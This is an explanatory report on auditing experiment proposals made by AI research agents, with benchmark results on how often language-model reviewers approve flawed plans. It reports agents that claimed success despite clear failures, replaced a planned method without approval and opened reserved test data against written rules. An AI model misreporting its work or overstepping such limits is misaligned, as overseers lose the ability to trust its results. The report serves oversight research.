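Even if the auditor catches all 60 planted hazards, the true miss rate could still be 5 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, the auditor would have to catch about 300 in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of hazard that somebody thought to plant. The group can't count on catching other kinds after training either. Anthropic added new tests after its pre-release checks failed to warn it of severe misalignment, and it still finds it hard to identify the most concerning behaviours reliably before release.

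## Checking whether the experiment can answer its question

An experiment can be within budget, new and safe, and still be unable to answer its question. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe a chain of six agents they built to turn machine-learning ideas into finished papers. They tried it on four ideas, and three failed. One failed project ran with a single seed and tested a hypothesis too simple to support any conclusion. Another planned to train on a fixed set of recorded frames, although the method it built on, Dreamer, has to gather new experience as it learns. Four ideas are too few to show how common such flaws are, but an auditor could have found each of these before the run.

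Soundness is too broad to check directly, so the auditor can instead check whether some result would contradict each claim, whether the baseline gets fair treatment, whether the test data are separate, whether the metric measures the claim, whether the rules for success and stopping are fixed, and whether the experiment uses enough seeds.

### Claims and the results that could contradict them

The auditor lists the proposal's claims and looks for the experiment that tests each one. It then tries to identify a result that would count against the claim. If no result would, the experiment can't test that claim.

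Suppose the weighted-loss proposal claims that the new loss raises accuracy because the model learns hard words better. The plan compares the accuracy of the two models, which tests whether the loss helps but not why. Any uneven weighting might help, for instance by making training a little noisier. The proposer can add an arm that gives the same extra weights to randomly chosen words. If that arm does just as well, the explanation is wrong. The proposer could also claim only the gain in accuracy, which needs no extra arm.

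### Fair baselines

A new method may beat the standard one only because the proposer put more work into it. In a flawed version of the plan, the agent tries ten learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training) with the weighted loss but only the group's default with the standard loss. In the repaired plan, the agent tries the same ten with both losses and gives both equal compute, so if each step takes 20 per cent longer with the weighted loss, the standard model trains for 20 per cent more steps.

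A baseline can get equal treatment and still be broken. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the baseline scored 95 per cent below established benchmarks, but the project still went on to test its hypothesis. Almost any working method would have beaten that baseline. A proposal can guard against this by stating the score the baseline must reach, taken from the registry or a published result. The harness then releases the rest of the budget only after the baseline reaches that score.

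### Training and test data

A model can score well by recognising material from its training data without having learned anything general. This can happen even if no example appears in both training and test. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes using an autonomous research program to build a system that names songs at live concerts by the band Goose. The program had to learn to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. It paired recordings and divided the pairs at random between training and testing, so performance A could appear with B in training and with C in the test. The program's report showed a clean split, but the classifier might have recognised A instead of learning to compare the two performances.

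Every test pair has this leak, whatever the random draw. Ten performances make 45 pairs, and each pair shares a performance with 16 others. If the program holds out nine pairs for testing, each test pair can have at most eight of its 16 in the test set, so at least eight must be in the training set.

The fix is to assign whole performances to training or testing first, then form pairs only within each group. When Meiklejohn had the split corrected, the classifier scored lower, though some useful signal remained. The auditor has to work out what the result should generalise to, such as new performances, new patients or new documents, and check that the plan separates the data at that level. For the weighted loss, the main danger is that the training text contains the test questions, so the plan should include a search for them before training starts.

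### Metrics and success rules

Ho and colleagues give an example of a proposal whose measurements don't match its claims. It concerns the activation function, a simple operation that a neural network applies to the numbers passing between its layers. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The proposal is to use the absolute value instead, which is expected to produce more "individualized" representations that suit image generation. The planned test is to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on handwritten digits and compare the output images by eye.

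The plan doesn't define individualisation in a measurable way. An autoencoder only reconstructs images it receives, so even perfect copies wouldn't show that the network could produce new ones. A repaired plan could measure how often two different images get nearly the same representation. It could also use a model that generates images from scratch and rate their quality with a numerical score chosen in advance.

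The proposal also has to define success. Suppose the agent plans to evaluate the weighted model at ten points during training and compare its best score with the standard model's final score. If the ten scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would be about 1.5 points above their average by chance. Scores from one run tend to move together, so the actual advantage would be smaller but would still favour the new loss. The proposal should instead compare both models at the same final step and state the smallest gain that would count as success.

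With two weighted arms, the proposal should also name one main comparison, because testing both against the standard loss at the 5 per cent level gives a close to 10 per cent chance of at least one false success. If the stopping rule halts runs whose error shoots up, the harness must apply it in every arm and keep the halted runs in the results. Otherwise, a loss that often makes training unstable will look better than it is.

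### How many seeds are enough

The number of seeds depends on how much results vary by chance and how small a difference the group wants to detect:

Seeds per arm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² ÷ *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation between seeds, and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so when there is no real difference, the test still reports one in 1 out of 20 experiments. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance (the power) of detecting a difference of size *δ* if it exists. The factor of 2 is there because both arms vary.

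Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and the group cares about a gain of one point. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 1 ÷ 1 = 15.7, or 16 seeds per arm. With three seeds per arm, the experiment can reliably detect only effects of about 2.3 points or more.

The formula is a normal approximation that treats *σ* as known. Its results are slightly optimistic for few seeds, because the group then has to estimate *σ* from a handful of runs. A t-test allows for that uncertainty. The table shows each method's estimate of the smallest difference the experiment can detect with 80 per cent power when the standard deviation is one point.

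| Seeds per arm | Normal approximation | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| 63 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

If the weighted loss really improves accuracy by one point, a t-test on three seeds per arm would detect the gain only about one time in six. The other five times, the registry would probably record that the loss doesn't work, and other agents might stop trying it.

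The proposer can take *σ* from earlier baseline runs in the registry. In AgentX-Model, repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.0022 in AUC, so detecting a gain of 0.002 would take about 19 runs per arm, but the calibration experiment had two healthy runs.

Sixteen seeds in each of the three weighted-loss arms would mean 48 runs instead of 15, so the auditor should consider cheaper designs before asking for more compute. The proposer could drop the mild weighting or use a smaller model. It could also pair the runs, giving both arms the same starting parameters and the same order of training text. If the paired results have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of seeds the formula gives for each arm is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*, so a correlation of 0.5 would halve it to about eight. A pilot can show whether the correlation is that high. If none of this is possible, the proposer should state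 that the experiment can detect only large gains.

More seeds don't make up for a small test set. If a model answers about half of 500 questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Testing two models on the same questions reduces the error in the difference between their scores but doesn't remove it.

### One grade or separate questions

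An auditor may know all these checks and still approve a plan that fails one, depending on how the group asks for the verdict. The simplest format is one overall grade. In Ho and colleagues' standard prompt, a language model reads a hypothesis and its experiments, explains its reasoning step by step, and labels the plan "low" or "high". A "high" plan has a clear and meaningful hypothesis, rigorous controls, suitable metrics, and appropriate baselines and ablations (runs with one component removed to show what it contributes). The prompt includes no instructions for weighing one serious gap against a list of strengths.

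MUTUD is a proposed method that trains a speech system on sound and video but runs it on only one of them. The proposal claims that the model will be more accurate than one trained on sound alone and will need less computation than one that uses both. It plans three tasks with well-known datasets, standard accuracy metrics and sensible baselines, but it lists no measurement of computation, which the second claim requires. GPT-5.4 flagged the omission but still graded the plan "high". Claude Opus 4.6 also flagged it, but suggested that the plan might cover efficiency implicitly. A simple fix would be to record the running time and memory use, on the same hardware, of the MUTUD model and the model that uses both sound and video.

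Something similar happened with FreeLM, a small language model that its proposers expected to handle many tasks without fine-tuning (extra training for each task). Its training data included examples from the evaluation tasks, while the larger models in the comparison had seen at most a few. The conference reviewers called the comparison unfair. GPT-5.4 also flagged possible unfairness, but leaned towards "high" because the plan included baselines, ablations and standard metrics. A fairer plan would train an ordinary model of the same size on the same task data, and test both models mainly on tasks absent from that data.

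Ho and colleagues hypothesize, based on a few cases, that models give familiar benchmarks and ablations too much weight compared with gaps in testing the central claim. This would also explain why a generic checklist can fail. MUTUD has baselines, ablations and standard metrics, so it passes every item even though no one measured efficiency.

A rubric avoids this only if its questions refer to the proposal's own claims. For MUTUD, asking "Which measurement will show that the model needs less computation?" exposes the gap, but asking "Are the metrics standard?" doesn't. The auditor should answer each question separately and quote the part of the plan that supports the answer. A failure on an essential question then blocks approval, even if the other answers are good.

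Reviewers' criticisms can be split into separate, labelled points. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract 1,076 points from the reviews of 117 research ideas in four sciences, and experts checked them. Each point is labelled as a strength or a weakness, and as major or minor. In a brain-imaging study of attention, for example, the lack of a neutral condition for comparison is a major weakness, and an unclear rule for selecting data is a minor one. An auditor that used the same labels could prevent minor strengths from outweighing a major weakness. A rubric still misses flaws that nobody thought to include, so it should end with an open question about how the experiment is most likely to mislead.

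### Scoring a plan from earlier research

ScholarEval bases its judgements on published research. A language model first extracts the plan's methods, which can include experiments, analyses and algorithms, and ranks them by importance. For each method, it writes a search query of up to 70 words and searches 285.6 million passages from research papers. The system collects the papers that the matching passages cite, downloads those it can get, and extracts their abstracts, methods and results. The model discards irrelevant papers and summarises what the others did, what they found and under what conditions.

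The model uses these summaries to write the evidence for and against each method and suggest improvements. It also scores each method's soundness from 0 to 10, and the score for the whole idea is the average. A separate part of the system judges how much the idea would add to existing work.

The search makes the criticism easier to check. When Moussa and colleagues asked four language models to review ideas without searching, at least 14 to 23 per cent of their references were invalid, depending on the model. ScholarEval had no invalid references. In a blind study, 18 experts found its suggestions more helpful for refining their ideas than those of OpenAI Deep Research, a general research agent. A review takes about 12 minutes and costs up to $3 with some models, far less than a long training run.

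The average is less useful for deciding whether to approve. Here are some invented scores for the version of the weighted-loss experiment that compares final training losses:

| Method in the plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Train a model with 1 billion parameters on ordinary text | 9 |
| Use the same text for both arms | 9 |
| Repeat each run with several seeds | 8 |
| Give extra weight to hard words | None, because the search found no relevant papers |
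| Compare the two final training losses | 2 |

The average of the four scores is 7, even though the last method ruins the experiment. The one new idea in the plan isn't included, because ScholarEval doesn't score a method when it can't find relevant literature. New methods are the most likely to go unscored. An approval rule should therefore use the lowest score and treat a missing score as an open question.

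Even the 2 may be too hopeful. Researchers often compare training losses, which works well when both models' losses are calculated with the same formula, so a search could find plenty of support for the method. But evidence that the method worked elsewhere doesn't show that it can test this claim. Even with a pass mark of 8, ScholarEval approved about two-thirds of the flawed proposals in Ho and colleagues' tests.

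*InnoEval* describes another evaluator that draws on outside knowledge but judges ideas from several perspectives, partly in response to the "flattened evaluation dimensions" of existing methods. Separate judgements help an auditor only if the approval rule doesn't merge them.

### Rules that should run as code

An experiment can break the rules in its plan even if the plan passes every check. After several problems, including the leak between pairs, Meiklejohn started a second round of research under a written method. The method reserved 25 recordings of five songs for a final test, to be opened only after the approach was chosen. The program's analyses opened 22 of them before then. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing blocked access to them.

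The written method also warned against treating the first and last 90 seconds of every recording as composed music and the middle as improvisation, but the code did so. After Meiklejohn abandoned both rounds, 1,120 files from them remained in storage outside the project folder, and a later round loaded 131 of these to calculate a threshold. Removing the 131 files changed the threshold only slightly, but the program had no complete record of where its files had come from.

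An auditor would have had good reason to approve the second plan, because its rules were sensible. But as Meiklejohn points out, describing a safeguard in a natural-language instruction does not enforce it. The harness has to enforce whatever it can, and the auditor judges the rest.

| Check | What code can enforce | What the auditor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Every claim names an experiment and a result that would contradict it | Whether that result really would contradict the claim |
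| Baseline | Equal tuning and compute, and a minimum score before the main runs start | Whether a stronger baseline exists |
| Data | No performance, patient or document on both sides of the split, and no access to the final test | The level at which to separate the data |
| Metric | The evaluation code matches the approved version | Whether the metric measures the claim |
| Success and stopping | The same rules for every arm, with no changes after approval | Whether the required gain is large enough to matter |
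| Seeds | The promised number of runs, including failed ones | Whether the estimates of *σ* and *δ* are reasonable |

For the song classifier, the data check takes one line of code, which compares the lists of training and test performances and stops the run if they share an entry. The group should try the check on a split with a deliberate overlap to make sure the run stops. For the final test, the harness can keep the recordings where the research agent can't read them, run the finished model itself and return the score. It should also log each use of the recordings, because they stop being independent evidence once a score has influenced what the agent tries next.

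Code should apply the success rule too. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents repeatedly reported success despite clear failures, and traced this to evaluations that relied on the agents' reports instead of the raw logs. In one project, the coding agent hit time limits after 1 per cent of the training steps and decided to replace the planned method with a simpler one. A run like that could finish and produce a respectable score for an experiment that nobody had approved. The harness can catch the crudest substitutions, for example by checking that training uses the weighted loss, but a reviewer still has to compare the code with the plan.

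### What review before results achieves in human science

Registered reports, which journals review before any data exist, offer the best evidence on whether reviewing methods in advance improves research. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea to a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s. The modern format began at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, and *Practical routes to preregistration* reports that more than 300 journals now offer it. If the plan passes review, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. Researchers may still add exploratory analyses once they have the data.

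At this stage, reviewers can still improve the experiment. *Registered reports in forensic science* mentions that they can suggest better statistical models and designs with more power. For a machine-learning proposal, increasing statistical power would often mean running more seeds.

*Preregistration in practice* reports that the best-known comparison, by Scheel and colleagues, found positive results in 44 per cent of published registered reports in psychology and 96 per cent of published psychology papers without preregistration. Two other comparisons, which also included studies with registered but unreviewed plans, found smaller gaps of 48 against 66 per cent and 64 against 79 per cent.

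It's unlikely that 96 per cent of psychologists' hypotheses are right, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth. But review of the methods can't be the only reason it's lower. The promise to publish also removes the incentive to hide a negative result, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a more direct comparison of quality, in which 353 researchers used 19 criteria to compare 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis. They found no difference in novelty or creativity, which is some reassurance that strict review in advance needn't make research dull. However, human experts reviewed the plans for the registered reports, so these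 results indicate what an automated auditor could achieve if its judgement were as good as theirs.

A research group can copy the promise to publish as well as the review. If a proposer agent gets the same credit for a clear negative result as for a gain, the group isn't rewarding it for moving the threshold partway through the experiment. The registry should record the outcome of the approved comparison first and list anything the agent tried afterwards as exploratory.

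## How often automated reviewers approve flawed proposals

Strict approval rules achieve little if the auditor doesn't recognise a flawed plan. SoundnessBench measures how often language models can do this from a proposal's text alone. With ordinary instructions, 12 models approved an average of 74 per cent of the flawed proposals.

### Turning papers back into proposals

Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to the ICLR conferences of 2022 to 2026. ICLR reviewers score soundness separately from novelty and presentation, on a scale that goes up to 4. The researchers kept only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and closely agreed on soundness. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and flawed if it was 2 or less, and dropped those in between. This left 1,099 papers from 39 areas of machine learning, of which 641 were sound and 458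 flawed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper back into a proposal, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments in nearly the original wording and leaving out the results. To catch anything Gemini had invented, GPT-5.4 split each proposal into separate claims, and another model looked for support for each claim in the original paper. A proposal stayed in the test if at least 70 per cent of its claims had support. This check doesn't detect omissions, so a proposal could still pass if it left out, for example, the number of seeds the paper used.

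The conference reviewers had seen the results, so their scores might reflect a disappointing outcome as well as a bad plan. To address this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. Each proposal went to one researcher who knew the area.

### Approval rates under two prompts

The standard prompt asks for a single grade, "low" or "high". The strict prompt sets the same task but tells the model to answer "low" unless the plan is clearly strong. For six of the models, the table shows the percentage of proposals each model approved under each prompt, using the conference reviewers' labels.

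| Model | Flawed, standard | Sound, standard | Flawed, strict | Sound, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0 | 99.4 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 98.9 | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0 | 96.1 | 10.9 | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 97.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all 12 | 74.0 | 91.8 | 19.9 | 36.2 |

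With the standard prompt, nine of the 12 models approved more than 70 per cent of the flawed proposals. The strict prompt cut false approvals to about a fifth, but the models also rejected almost two-thirds of the sound proposals.

The gap between the approval rates for sound and flawed plans measures how well a reviewer tells them apart. It is zero for a reviewer that approves at random and 100 percentage points for a perfect one. The average gap was 18 points under the standard prompt and 16 under the strict one. On average, then, the strict prompt made the models reject more plans but did not make them better at telling sound plans from flawed ones.

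The average combines opposite reactions to the strict prompt. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points under the standard prompt, the best of any model, but rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 was lenient under the standard prompt, with a gap of 25 points, and improved to 39 under the strict one. The two models were about equally good when each used its better prompt. A group that chose the strict prompt by testing Claude and then switched its auditor to GPT-5.4 would have every proposal rejected.

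If a group ran every proposal in the benchmark, 42 per cent of its experiments would be flawed. Running only the proposals that the average model approved under the standard prompt would lower that to 37 per cent, and using GPT-5.4 as the reviewer would lower it to 25 per cent. Real proposals come in a different mix, and many would fall in the middle range that the benchmark leaves out, which are harder to judge.

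### Possible reasons for the leniency

ICLR papers and their reviews are public, so models might have seen them in training. But a model that had memorised the reviews should have caught more of the flawed proposals. Models whose training data ended before the 2026 submissions, and which had therefore probably not seen them, approved 77 per cent of the flawed proposals from that year, against 74 per cent on the full set. Hiding the names of methods changed the approval rates by about one percentage point.

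Another possible cause of leniency is instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests and may also make it too agreeable. Ho and colleagues compared a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model before and after this stage. The two versions approved 81.0 and 80.8 per cent of the flawed proposals, so instruction tuning doesn't explain the leniency, at least in this model.

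Using a larger model didn't solve the problem either. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, to the one with 35 billion, approvals of sound proposals rose from 71.8 to 92.8 per cent, but approvals of flawed ones also rose, from 69.0 to 80.8 per cent. The larger models were somewhat better at telling the proposals apart, as the gap between the two rates grew from 3 to 12 points and reached 17 in the largest model, with 122 billion parameters. Under the strict prompt, no Qwen3.5 model of any size approved more than a third of the sound proposals.

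ScholarEval, which scores the methods in a plan against published research, approved every proposal when the pass mark was 5 or 6 out of 10. At 7, it rejected fewer than 3 per cent of the flawed ones. The table compares its results at the strictest pass mark, 8, with those of direct prompting on the 396 proposals for which ScholarEval found relevant literature on at least 80 per cent of the methods.

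| Reviewer | Flawed approved (%) | Sound approved (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarEval, pass mark 8 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 8 |
| Standard prompt | 92.6 | 98.3 | 6 |
| Strict prompt | 11.1 | 27.1 | 16 |

Ho and colleagues rank ScholarEval above both prompts on macro F1, a score that penalises a reviewer for giving nearly every proposal the same verdict. The strict prompt did better on the gap between approval rates for sound and flawed proposals. ScholarEval's literature search didn't make it a dependable filter on either measure. A small change in the pass mark took it from approving almost every proposal to rejecting a quarter of the sound ones.

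A rule based only on proposal length separated flawed proposals from sound ones better than the average language model did. It approved 41.5 per cent of the flawed proposals and 63.3 per cent of the sound ones, a gap of 22 points. This result partly reflects the rule's cut-off, which Ho and colleagues set halfway between the average lengths of the two groups. A group couldn't use the rule as an auditor, because proposers would soon learn to write longer proposals. Even so, the comparison shows that the average model gained little from reading the plan.

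Leniency also varied by subject. The models approved about 50 per cent of flawed proposals in neuroscience and cognitive science, 58 per cent in optimisation, and 89 per cent in applications to vision, audio and language. Some of these areas contain few proposals, so the exact figures are uncertain. The last group has many familiar benchmarks, and the models may again have given them too much weight.

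### Obvious flaws and subtle ones

The models' approvals depend partly on the methods. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals, kept each hypothesis, and replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from a different field. A speech recognition method, for example, might be tested on photographs of streets. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of the original proposals but only one of the altered versions.

A group can probably rely on a model like GPT-5.4 to stop a plan that makes no sense, but this test is weak evidence of how well it catches ordinary mistakes. Few proposers would choose a dataset from the wrong field. They are more likely to leave out a control or tune the baseline less than their own method, and GPT-5.4 approved more than a third of the naturally flawed proposals.

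In some of those cases, including MUTUD and FreeLM, it had found the problem before approving the plan. For FreeLM, it explained that it had to choose between "low" and "high", and the plan was closer to "high". Most auditors can also return a proposal for revision. An auditor with that option might well have asked for the efficiency measurements missing from the MUTUD proposal. SoundnessBench doesn't allow this verdict, so some of the false approvals it records might have been useful requests for revision in a real system.

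The comments on a sound proposal look similar, however. That proposal would add random noise to a method for steering a language model's behaviour, to protect the private examples that the method learns from. The conference reviewers gave it 3.25 out of 4 for soundness. GPT-5.4 objected that the plan didn't explain how it would account for the privacy guarantee, called this "the most important issue", listed several missing ablations, and approved the plan. In all three cases, GPT-5.4 praised the hypothesis and baselines, complained about missing details, and approved the proposal. An auditor that returned every proposal with complaints like these would return the good ones too. Three selected examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the models have more trouble deciding which faults matter than finding them.

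### How far to trust the labels

A critic could say that the labels are wrong. The conference reviewers judged whole papers, so they may have marked down a reasonable plan for poor execution, and a model would be correct to approve that plan.

The 327 expert judgements resolve much of this objection. Under the standard prompt, the models approved an average of 64.8 per cent of the proposals the experts judged flawed and 91 per cent of those they judged sound. The drop from 74.0 per cent comes from the choice of proposals, not from the conference labels exaggerating the problem. On the same 327 proposals, the conference labels give a nearly identical false-approval rate of 65.3 per cent, and on the proposals where both sets of labels agree, the rate is 63.3 per cent.

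The published percentages also imply how often the experts and the conference reviewers agreed:

| | Expert: sound | Expert: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Conference reviewers: sound** | 69 | 50 |
| **Conference reviewers: flawed** | 17 | 191 |

The experts and the conference reviewers agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80 per cent. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would agree on about 56 per cent. In most of the disagreements, the experts rejected a plan that the conference reviewers had called sound. The experts may have seen real weaknesses that the conference reviewers excused because the results were good. They may also have objected because Gemini left out details that were in the original paper.

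These counts allow a rough comparison between experts and models. If the conference labels are correct, the experts approved 8 per cent of the flawed proposals and 58 per cent of the sound ones, a gap of 50 points. On the same proposals, the average model approved 65 per cent of the flawed ones and 84 per cent of the sound ones, a gap of 18 points. GPT-5.4 approved 27 and 56 per cent, so it approved about as many sound proposals as the experts but more than three times as many flawed ones.

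This comparison doesn't measure the limit of human performance, and Ho and colleagues don't claim to have measured it. Only one expert judged each proposal, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed. Some experts may also have recognised a published paper. Still, people who knew the field got considerably more out of the same text, which makes it hard to argue that a proposal without results contains too little information to judge.

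The conference labels could also be too generous, in which case some of the strict prompt's rejections would be correct. Ho and colleagues tested this on papers that the conference had selected for a talk or other distinction, which are more likely to be sound. Under the strict prompt, the models rejected 61.3 per cent of these papers, compared with 63.8 per cent of all the proposals labelled sound. The strict prompt also performed poorly against the expert labels, with the models approving only about a third of the plans that the experts considered sound.

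The test covers one field, which matters less for an auditor of machine-learning experiments than for a general reviewer of science. A greater limitation is that each model was given only a short text. It couldn't open the starting code or earlier results, whereas the Auditor in AgentX-Model did so when it found the wrong prediction output. The 74 per cent figure therefore applies to a model that judges a proposal from its text alone, and an auditor with access to the group's records may do better.

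### Newer models and planted flaws

All 12 models tested in SoundnessBench are now at least a generation old. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They rebuilt experiment plans from 981 papers that had earned a talk or a similar distinction at three major machine-learning conferences. A language model then made a copy of each plan with one flaw added, such as giving the new method more tuning than its baseline. The typical edit changed only 2 per cent of a plan of about 1,050 words. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs of original and flawed plans.

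The model sees both versions and chooses the sounder one, then does the same with the order reversed. It gets a point only if it is right both times, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Opus 5 scored 77.9 per cent. Fable 5 declined to answer some pairs and scored 79.6 per cent on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the better models in SoundnessBench, scored 43 per cent. It often picked the right plan in one order and the wrong one in the other, and it usually did better when the original came first.

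An auditor rarely has a clean copy of the plan for comparison, so Ebadian and colleagues also had the models score each plan by itself from 0 to 100. They then counted how often the original scored higher than its flawed copy. Opus 5 got 68.8 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it could see both versions. Rubrics written for each item didn't close the gap, so better scoring criteria may not be enough by themselves.

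Judging by their explanations, the models sometimes preferred a flawed plan because it was more specific, or because it openly disclosed the practice that was its flaw. They also sometimes accepted a bad choice as standard in the field or repeated the plan's own justification for it. As with MUTUD, they often identified the problem but gave it too little weight. They did better when they were told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when they were told the type of flaw. An auditor could therefore search for one type of flaw at a time, but the models in the experiment had been told that a flaw existed. An auditor told to find a leak in every proposal might report leaks that aren't there.

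Longer reasoning also helped, with diminishing returns. But Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their highest, so upgrading the auditor's model would probably help more than letting an old one reason longer.

These scores don't translate into a false-approval rate, because a model could rank a plan above its flawed copy and still approve both. Each copy contained one isolated flaw in an otherwise strong plan, which makes the task easier than reviewing a real proposal. But the researchers removed pairs that a selection of models had already solved in both orders, so the remaining pairs are harder than average. This filtering may also have lowered those models' scores relative to those of newer models.

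Some of the planted flaws are debatable. After people with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86 per cent of all the pairs were valid. Among the sampled pairs that three of the strongest models all failed, only 66 per cent were valid. A model could therefore lose points for disagreeing with a label that some experts would also dispute, so a perfect score wouldn't be a sensible target.

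Newer models are clearly better at this task than those from early 2026, and they would probably also approve fewer flawed proposals in SoundnessBench, though how many fewer is unknown. Neither set of results includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Human reviewers and AI reviewers

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared people and AI systems as reviewers of short research plans. For each of eight research projects, a researcher wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two AI systems then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

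| Reviewer | Plans by people | Plans by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four researchers (average) | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

People and AI reviewers gave the human plans nearly the same scores, but the AI reviewers rated the AI plans almost a point higher than people did. The difference was more than a point for clarity and structure, and about 0.6 to 0.75 points for how well the methods suited the goal, which suggests that much of the AI reviewers' preference was for tidy writing. Both AI reviewers gave their highest average score to plans by ChatGPT, so they didn't favour their own company's model.

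The study did not plant flaws in these plans or establish which were sound, so it can't give a false-approval rate. It is also small, it covers physics and astronomy, and its four human reviewers often disagreed. But it raises the concern that SoundnessBench may understate how often an auditor in an automated system would approve flawed plans. The benchmark's proposals come from conference papers that people probably wrote most of, whereas such an auditor mostly reads proposals by other agents and may favor their style. The auditor and proposer would share that preference even if they ran on different companies' models.

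Human reviewers also make many errors, as the DiscoveryAgent study showed. In 2021, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference measured the consistency of its reviewing by sending about 10 per cent of submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026).

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a version of the same paper published in *Nature*, uses that experiment as a benchmark for an automated reviewer. The reviewer is part of The AI Scientist, a system that produces complete machine-learning papers. The reviewer writes five reviews of each paper and combines them into a decision. For the human figures below, one committee's decision counts as the correct answer for the other, while the automated reviewer's decisions are checked against ICLR's actual decisions.

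| Reviewer | Accepts a rejected paper | Rejects an accepted paper |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% |

When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections count equally, the committees were right 66 per cent of the time and the automated reviewer 66 to 69 per cent. These similar scores support the claim that the automated reviewer predicts decisions about as well as people do. But its errors were mostly of the opposite kind, since it accepted around half of the rejected papers, compared with about one in six for the human committees.

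Part of the difference comes from quotas rather than better judgement, because conferences have limited places and their committees must turn down good papers. The two conferences also received different papers. Even so, a group that replaced a human panel with a model of "human-level" accuracy could approve about three times as many flawed proposals. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure when the main harm from an error is a wasted training run.

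### Reviews of finished papers

Automated reviewers are about as lenient with finished papers as with proposals, although finished papers should be easier to review. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, in which three commercial coding agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An automated reviewer from Stanford read only the manuscripts. To calibrate it, the researchers also gave it 200 papers written by people, half of which ICLR had accepted in 2025. The reviewer gives scores and comments but no verdict, so the researchers read each review and decided whether it amounted to an acceptance. By this count, it accepted 76 per cent of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52 per cent of those that ICLR had rejected.

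Its average scores for the two groups differed by only 0.25 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.52 for the human reviewers. It also gave 102 papers by FARS, the automated system whose output human volunteers had rated at 3.17, an average score of 5.06. The volunteers may have read a somewhat different selection of papers, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost two points.

Zhang and colleagues then had the three agents review the 117 papers with access to the code and logs. The average scores fell by 0.42 to 0.86 points, depending on which agent had written the paper. Human inspectors found that about half of the papers had too few experiments to support their conclusions, for example because they used only one small dataset or one seed. In about a quarter, the agent's experiments didn't match its plan. The inspectors judged that none of the papers would meet the standard of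 a leading conference, although the automated reviewer had accepted 41 per cent of those by Claude Code.

Other tests on finished work also show that automated reviewers catch blatant errors more reliably than subtle ones. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an auditing agent on structured records of finished research with planted errors. The agent caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment, but only 5 of 23 errors in a category that the researchers considered minor. Real errors are even harder to find. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark of 91 errors in published papers, all confirmed by the papers' authors. No model found more than 21.1 per cent of them, and at least 93.9 per cent of the errors each model reported weren't on the list. Those models are now old, and some of the unlisted errors may have been genuine.

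Persuasive writing can also mislead automated reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers written to deceive them. A proposer agent can have the same effect without intending to deceive. If it revises its proposals until the auditor approves them, it may simply learn which phrases win approval.

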